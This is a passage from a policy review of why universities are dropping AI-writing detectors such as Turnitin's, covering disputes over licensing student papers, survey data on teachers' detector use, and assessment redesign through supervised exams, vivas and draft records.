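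Two academics at Rhodes University, also in South Africa, welcomed Cape Town's decision in Daily Maverick's *Turning off AI detection software is the right call for SA universities*. They describe a student whose professor demanded proof of originality after Turnitin flagged 30% of her text. She paid $19 for GPTZero, which flagged partly different passages. Each program also flagged a different one of the professor's own assignment questions. The different results for her essay are a fair reason not to treat highlighted sentences as evidence. The assignment questions prove less, because detectors need a few hundred words to work with.

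Curtin University in Western Australia went further than the others. In its *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025), the university told students that it would remove the feature on 1 January 2026 but keep text matching. Its staff guide is based on the premise that nobody can reliably detect or prohibit AI use in unsupervised work. Staff can still prohibit it in secure (supervised) assessments. This is more consistent than the position at Washington State, where an instructor can still forbid AI in a take-home essay but has lost one way of noticing when a student ignores the rule.

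### Who may use students' papers?

In 2026 a different dispute arose over what Turnitin does with the papers it receives. Arcadia University in Pennsylvania had tried the detector that spring, held 13 workshops on it and decided to keep it, but its lawyers then advised against the new contract, and the service ended in June. Arcadia told staff that the contract gave Turnitin a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use student papers in developing products, "including those that leverage artificial intelligence". Arcadia's reasons for ending the service did not include the detector's accuracy.

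The same phrase had already appeared in the University of Ottawa's *5A* (2025), a set of contract terms that also limits how Turnitin may use papers. Turnitin may train its detector on a customer's papers only if the customer has switched the detector on and does not use a private repository. It may not give papers to outside AI companies to train their models. Under terms like these, switching off the detector keeps papers out of its training data, even if the university still uses text matching, as Arcadia does. Arcadia's notice doesn't mention any such limits.

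The other option is a private repository, a database of student papers that only the university can use. Toronto Metropolitan University introduced one in April, according to *Do you use Turnitin on your Brightspace Assignments?* (2026). Turnitin still compares work by the university's students with the internet and published sources, but other universities can no longer detect when their students submit a copy of a paper stored there.

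British universities faced a new Turnitin user agreement, due on 14 July 2026. Piatt (2026), in *Turnitin End User License Agreement (EULA) and AI changes*, told staff at Sussex that Turnitin had paused the agreement after sector bodies intervened the day before, and later that nothing would change during 2026–27. The University of Southampton still objected, in *Turnitin* (2026), that the company intended to return to the changes the following year. The university is giving up the whole service, including text matching, and has said that courses starting from 14 September 2026 should not use it. It was still looking for a replacement when it made the decision, according to its page *Leaving Turnitin*.

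Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (2026) reports that Turnitin denied the accusation. The company said that it did not use student work to train Clarity, its writing tool with an AI assistant, but that it "may use anonymised student submissions" to improve its detection and assessment tools. A detector is also an AI service, so the denial does not address much of Southampton's objection.

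The University of Melbourne trusts Turnitin's detector more than rivals such as ZeroGPT because the company trained it on some twenty years of student writing. Melbourne cites this training as a reason to keep using the detector, although the same practice drove Arcadia and Southampton away.

### Keeping the detector as one item of evidence

Universities follow roughly three policies. Some, such as the University of British Columbia, provide no detector. Others provide one but treat its score as one piece of evidence among several. The rest leave the choice to each instructor, either by design or because they have withdrawn their own detector without forbidding others.

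Melbourne treats the detector's score as one item of evidence. It tells staff that the tool has "significant benefits", that much of the criticism concerns poor free detectors, and that critics wrongly assume a high score leads automatically to an allegation. A high score "alone does not constitute grounds for making an allegation". Staff must first find other evidence, such as invented references, odd file metadata or a marked difference from the student's earlier work. Until they do, they may talk to the student but not accuse them.

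The University of Regina explains to staff how to read Turnitin's scores, including the separate estimate of how much text a paraphrasing tool has reworked. Before its lawyers intervened, Arcadia had called the score "a starting point, not a final verdict". It had kept the detector partly because it expected staff with a tool inside Turnitin to upload less student work to "unvetted sites".

To protect students, this policy depends on a ban on using a detector result as the only evidence. Such bans have a mixed record, and seem to prevent wrongful findings better than wrongful accusations. At Washington State, the hearing boards enforced the ban and cleared the students, but instructors had still brought the cases and each student had to go through a hearing. Accused students at Australian Catholic University also described long waits before the university cleared them.

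The rule that a detector score cannot be the only evidence is easy to satisfy with weak evidence. Melbourne's list of acceptable further evidence includes language that is "not typical" of the course or level, and an instructor who has just seen a high score may well find the language untypical. Adelphi's case against Orion Newby combined a score and a professor's impression in this way. Melbourne also tells its staff that a score cannot be the only evidence for an allegation, but tells its students that it would "not normally" be. A stricter rule would require evidence that someone who had not seen the score could check, and would let the integrity office turn away cases without it.

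### Do staff turn to other detectors?

Instructors can still paste essays into a detection website after their university switches off the detector in Turnitin. Pike (2024), an associate vice provost at Virginia Tech, wrote in *Comparing Notes* that without an institutional tool many staff had "likely turned to free web-based AI detectors". Pike was well placed to judge, but this was a guess, and none of the universities that switched off their detectors has published a before-and-after count of this use.

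Guidance from universities that have switched detectors off suggests that they expect some staff to keep using them. Montclair State advises against outside detectors because of the risk to student data, but also advises staff who choose to use one anyway. Davis wrote that Washington State "does not endorse" any detector, which some instructors took as a ban on all of them. But the same memo kept the rule against relying solely on "any AI detector", which would be little needed if no detector result could reach a hearing.

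A few universities set firmer limits on sharing student work with detector companies. The University of Minnesota's *What Faculty Should Know About GenAI Detectors* says that the university licenses no detector and that staff may not share student work with outside companies without explicit permission. The University of Kentucky warns that an essay remains the student's intellectual property, so staff need the student's consent before sending it to a company that has no agreement with the university. Removing names isn't enough, because personal experiences in the text can identify the writer.

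If staff do switch to free tools, students could be worse off. The openly available detectors that Park and colleagues tested varied greatly, and an instructor who uses one privately may never tell the student which one. A university that drops its detector therefore needs to decide whether outside results can be used as evidence in misconduct cases. Barring them would remove most of the incentive to collect them.

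### How many universities have each policy?

No reliable count exists of universities that have switched detectors off. The closest figures for the United States are from autumn 2023, when McDonald, Johri and colleagues read the public guidance of 116 leading research universities for *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education* (2024). They found that 44% discouraged detectors, which does not necessarily mean they had switched them off, and 23% gave advice on using them. LaFrance's *Governing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 50 flagship state universities, found widespread warnings against relying on detectors alone. Some universities discouraged detectors entirely and others allowed a score as a preliminary flag, but LaFrance did not count how many did each.

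Of the 55 policy documents analysed in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, 32 don't mention detectors, 16 reject them, five accept them only as an indicator and one requires them. These figures aren't a count of universities, because nine of the documents come from King's College London and about ten are publishers' rules for authors. The 32 documents that don't mention detectors are also hard to interpret, since a university can leave Turnitin's detector on without writing a policy about it.

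Even a full survey of public policies would miss many universities. Illingworth (2026), in *What UK university AI policies actually do*, searched for the AI policies of 163 British institutions and found that 67 had none that an outsider could find and open. Public announcements probably also make switching detectors off look more common than it is, because a university has to tell its staff when it switches one off but can renew a subscription without announcing it.

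## How many teachers use detectors, and can redesigned assessment replace them?

The best figures on teachers' use of AI detectors come from American schools. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that campaigns on privacy and civil rights, regularly surveys teachers of grades 6 to 12 (students aged roughly 11 to 18). In its 2025 survey, 43% of teachers said they regularly used a detector (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025, *Hand in Hand*).

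The previous year's charts, in the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Out of Step* (2025), break down detector use further. CDT asked teachers whether they used a tool to detect AI-generated student work, and offered four answers. Some 17% ran every written assignment through a detector, and 22% regularly used one but only when they already suspected a student. These two groups make up the 39% in the table below.

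| When CDT asked | Teachers | Regularly use a detector | Have only tried one | Have never used one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov–Dec 2023 | 460 | 68% | not given | not given |
| June–Aug 2024 | 1,006 | 39% | 21% | 39% |
| June–Aug 2025 | 806 | 43% | 27% | 29% |

Newspapers quote the 68% figure most often. *Up in the Air* (Dwyer and Laird, 2024) described these teachers as regular users and reported a rise of 30 percentage points in a year. If they were all regular users, regular use would have fallen by almost half by the following summer, which is hard to believe. The 68% probably includes teachers who had only tried a detector, since they and regular users together made up 60% in 2024.

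Another of Dwyer and Laird's results supports this. Among regular users, 72% knew of a student at their school who had got into trouble over AI, compared with 48% of teachers who did not use a detector. If these groups made up 68% and 32% of the sample, the overall figure would be 64%, which is what they report for all teachers. So they seem to have divided everyone into users and non-users, with no separate group for teachers who had only tried a detector. *More Teachers Are Using AI-Detection Tools* (Prothero, 2024) describes the 68% simply as teachers who had used a detector, which is the safer reading.

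The 2023 sample also produced high figures on other questions. In it, 83% of teachers had used generative AI themselves, compared with 67% the next summer. CDT's later charts measure change from a different survey, taken in summer 2023. The AI charts from that survey (Center for Democracy & Technology's *Survey Research on Parent, Student, and Teacher Experiences* (2023)) don't cover detector use, so there is no other figure to check the 30-point rise against.

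Between 2024 and 2025, the years that can be soundly compared, regular use of detectors rose by four percentage points, which could be chance in samples of this size. The share of teachers who had never used a detector fell by ten points, which is very unlikely to be chance. So more teachers have tried detectors, but it isn't clear that more use them regularly.

In 2024 only 29% of teachers said their training had covered how to use detectors, fewer than the 39% who regularly used one. One in five high school students in the same survey said that they or someone they knew had faced an unproven or mistaken accusation of cheating with AI. Several students may have had the same case in mind, so the figure isn't the share of students whom teachers wrongly accused.

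### University staff disagree about what cheating is

The 43% figure doesn't apply to university staff, because they teach older students, set longer essays and often work under a university policy on detectors. The headline findings of the large American faculty surveys cover cheating and workload but don't include a rate of detector use.

The American Association of Colleges and Universities and Elon University surveyed 1,057 US faculty between 29 October and 26 November 2025. Watson and Rainie, in *The AI Challenge*, report that 78% thought cheating on their campus had increased since AI tools became widely available, and 73% had dealt with integrity cases involving AI in their own courses. The respondents were already known to the association, and Watson and Rainie warn against generalising from them. The 73% figure is more reliable because it concerns the teachers' own students, whereas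 few teachers can know how much cheating happens across a whole campus.

*College Faculty Perceptions of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education* (Angehr, Bloem and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey, answered by more than 3,000 US faculty in summer 2025. Almost three-quarters believed their students were using AI to write essays or papers, and 46% believed that at least half of their students were. Faculty in English, history, the humanities and the social sciences, which depend on essays written at home, reported the most difficulty managing AI use. Mathematicians and engineers were among those who reported the least.

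The same teachers disagree about what counts as cheating. When Watson and Rainie asked about a student who follows a detailed AI-generated outline when writing a paper, 52% called this cheating, while 47% thought it was legitimate or weren't sure. When they asked about a student who writes a paper and then makes the edits an AI system recommends, 45% thought this was legitimate, while 55% thought it wasn't or weren't sure.

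A detector's score can conflict with many teachers' judgments in both of these cases. The student with the AI outline typed every sentence, so an accurate detector should give the paper a low score, although half the faculty would call it cheating. The student who accepted the edits may get a high score for something that nearly half would allow. A better detector wouldn't resolve this, because it would still measure the wording, while the teachers disagree about what kind of help to allow.

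The rules also vary from one classroom to the next. In the same survey, 87% of teachers had written their own AI policy for students, but only 35% said their department had one. A student could therefore use AI in the same way in two courses and break the rules in only one.

Academics also have this argument about their own writing. In *What's Really Fueling Higher Ed's AI "Witch Hunt"?*, Palmer (2026) describes how the student newspaper ran a Berkeley mathematics professor's opinion piece through Pangram. The detector rated it 33% AI-generated. The professor replied that she had used AI only to help edit the piece, which could be consistent with that score.

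In Britain, the share of students who use AI to help with assessments rose from 53% in late 2023 to 94% in late 2025, according to figures cited in *Use of AI in university coursework making it almost impossible to assess* (Goodman, 2026). Far fewer admit to putting AI text straight into their work. Most AI use falls short of that, and teachers disagree about it.

### The case for testing something else

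Advocates of redesign want universities to ask whether students have learned what the course teaches, instead of who typed the text. DeJager (2026) makes this argument for schools in *84% of students use AI for homework*. A polished paragraph written at home used to be fair evidence that a student could write fluently and had understood a story, but it no longer is. Teachers may need to watch students write to judge their fluency, and can ask them to explain the story to check their understanding.

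Before AI, students could already submit essays written by a parent or a paid ghostwriter. *Trained to stop learning*, a study of British students by the higher education news site Wonkhe, found that the gap between submitting work and understanding it predates AI, and that assessment design is widening it.

Between June and September 2026, England's university regulator, the Office for Students (OfS), and Advance HE, a body that works on university teaching, spoke to more than 300 staff and students. The OfS's *Making AI work for students* (2026) concludes that students can frequently use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without showing the knowledge the task is meant to test. It also says that detectors don't identify AI use consistently and that universities usually can't establish whether a student followed their AI policy. It recommends secure (supervised) assessment,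 which it says is often the most effective approach.

These findings come from conversations about staff and student experiences, so they don't measure how many assignments AI can complete. The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* (2025) describes an experiment in which Scarfe and colleagues (2024) submitted answers written entirely by AI to five undergraduate take-home exams at a British university. Markers missed 94% of them. On average, the AI answers scored half a grade boundary above those of real students, and AI models have improved a good deal since then.

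Many universities first responded to AI by changing their rules but not their assignments. A common example is the "traffic light" system, which labels each assignment red, amber or green according to how much AI use it allows. The labels help honest students, who often don't know what is allowed. But a red label on a take-home essay doesn't stop a student from using AI, so the teacher still has to look for signs of it, perhaps with a detector. Wonkhe (2026) reports a shift from traffic lights to a simpler division between open and closed assessments, based on interviews with leaders at more than 28 universities.

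### How Sydney's two lanes work

The University of Sydney bases its whole assessment policy on that division. Lane 1 is secure assessment, which the university relies on to verify that students have met the learning outcomes of their degree. Lane 2 is open assessment, such as an essay written at home, where teachers can't restrict or ban AI.

A student who uses AI in an open assignment must acknowledge it by naming the tool, version, publisher and web address and briefly describing how they used it. If a student doesn't acknowledge any AI use, the marker should assume there was none. The marker then grades the quality of the work against the published criteria and must not lower the mark because they suspect AI use. The criteria can penalise vague or bland prose if it is a fault in that subject, whether the student or AI wrote it. Invented references may still be misconduct, because they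 are fabrication whether or not the student used AI.

The University of Sydney has never given its teachers an AI detector, and they have little use for one under its two-lane assessment system, because lane 1 assessments are supervised in person and lane 2 assessments allow AI. The university overstates how unreliable the best detectors are, but the two lanes would make sense even if detectors were perfect.

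Sydney's system eliminates the middle category of unsupervised work in which some kinds of AI help are forbidden. A university that keeps such work still needs a way to enforce the rule, and redesigning other assessments in the course won't provide one. Misconduct is still possible in Sydney's lane 2, because a student can fail to acknowledge AI use, but the stakes are lower if the degree doesn't depend on that work.

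The weighting therefore matters. Suppose a course counts an open essay and a supervised exam equally, with a pass mark of 50. A student who has learned very little could get 75 for an essay written by AI and 30 in the exam, and pass with 52.5 despite failing the exam. Requiring students to pass the supervised part separately would prevent this.

### Supervised writing

The simplest secure task is an essay written in class or an exam hall, by hand or on a locked-down computer. Some schools already do this, and the OfS found that some universities had increased their use of closed-book exams and presentations. A supervised essay takes less staff time than talking to each student, and it tests whether students can write without help.

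A two-hour exam can't test everything an essay can, because students don't have time to find forty sources, change their mind about them and rewrite the argument three times. A provost quoted in Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026) considers "going analogue" a poor test of students' skills, which is a fair objection to a degree made up entirely of exams. In *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, Rust (2026) responds to press reports of the OfS advice by arguing that universities don't have to scrap coursework to protect the integrity of assessment. They can keep the long essay as unsupervised work, for practice and feedback, if a shorter supervised task checks what students learned from it. However, some students may not put six weeks into an essay that counts for little.

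Online courses are a harder case, as the instructors at Washington State pointed out. A university can ask students to travel to a test centre, which for some defeats the purpose of studying online, or watch them through a webcam. Vince Cable, a former leader of the Liberal Democrats, wants in-person exams to replace remote ones unless the remote exams are "fully secure", according to Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests ‘immediately’, urges report*. In CDT's 2024 survey, 61% of parents were concerned about remote proctoring software, which monitors a student's room and movements during a test. That was a higher share than for any other classroom technology listed. A university that drops detectors because they damage trust would gain little by replacing them with this software.

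The change may also disadvantage disabled students. Timed handwriting is hard for some, and the OfS notes that AI may particularly help students who are neurodivergent, disabled or working in a second language. Extra time, a computer or a different secure format can solve much of this, but someone has to arrange it for each student. *AI, assessment and belonging* (2026), from the British higher education think tank HEPI, expects courses to offer both AI-free and AI-supported tasks. A mixture would at least keep students' results from depending on a single format.

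### Vivas for everyone

When a viva is part of the course, every student takes it, so nobody arrives under suspicion, as they would after an accusation. The examiner can ask why a student chose a source or what would change their conclusion, without having to prove where the essay came from. A student who let AI write the essay and never understood it will struggle to answer.

A student who let AI write the essay and then studied it carefully may do well in a viva. That is acceptable if the course is meant to teach the subject. If the course is meant to teach writing, the student should write something under supervision instead, because a viva doesn't test writing.

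The main objection is workload. In a hypothetical course with 120 students, 15-minute vivas would take 30 staff hours, or 60 with a second examiner, not counting preparation, note-taking and missed appointments. If each essay takes 20 minutes to mark, the essays already need 40 hours, so vivas with one examiner would add 75% to the workload unless they replaced some of the marking.

A quicker option is to hold vivas for one student in five, chosen at random, which takes six hours. Over four such assignments, a student would have a 59% chance of at least one viva. That might put some students off cheating, but it leaves most essays unchecked, so random vivas work better as a deterrent than as proof that every graduate has met the standard.

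Money is a real difficulty. McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI*, accepts that universities are responsible for their standards but points out that most have no roadmap and little to invest. McVitty would have found more detail on how to do it more useful than further advice on what to do. Someone also has to fit the 30 hours into their timetable, and a department that can't find the time may well go back to the take-home essay and a detector.

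Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, objects that oral exams favour students who think quickly and speak comfortably over those who think slowly and write well. This is true of an oral exam that counts for most of the mark. It matters less if the exam is short, covers the student's own work, and is used only to decide whether they understand it. Students who stammer or are very anxious will still need another way to show their understanding.

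### Keeping a record of the drafts

Goldbach, who founded a company that sells software for documenting the writing process, proposes assessing drafts along with the essay. He argues that a student who works on an essay for six weeks leaves behind confused versions and abandoned arguments, while the record of an AI-generated essay contains only a single paste. He thinks AI can't fake such a history because it produces only a finished text.

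The University of Sydney disagrees, rightly warning that common AI tools can easily generate drafts and revision histories. A student can ask a chatbot for a weak first draft and two improved versions, or retype an AI essay over several evenings. A good drafting record is still useful evidence for an honest student, but it isn't enough on its own to show that a student earned a degree.

Software can make the record of a student's writing harder to fake by logging each keystroke and pause. But a more reliable record requires the university to watch students more closely as they write. Goldbach insists that he doesn't want surveillance, but a student whose mark depends on the log may see it as surveillance anyway. Students who draft on paper or dictate would also leave strange-looking logs through no fault of their own. Sydney requires teachers who want drafts to ask for them in the assignment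 instructions, and it doesn't treat missing drafts as a sign of guilt.

Teachers can get some of the same benefit without software by discussing an outline in week three and a draft in week five. They see the argument develop, and the student gets feedback while it can still help. This also takes time, but much of that time is spent teaching.

### Does redesign work?

The case for redesign rests mostly on reasoning and experience. Neither the summary of the OfS research nor Sydney's account compares learning, cheating or staff workload before and after assessment changed. Sydney published its account as it was finishing its first semester under the new framework, so it could hardly have had such results. The evidence that unsupervised essays are easy to complete with AI is much stronger than the evidence for any particular replacement.
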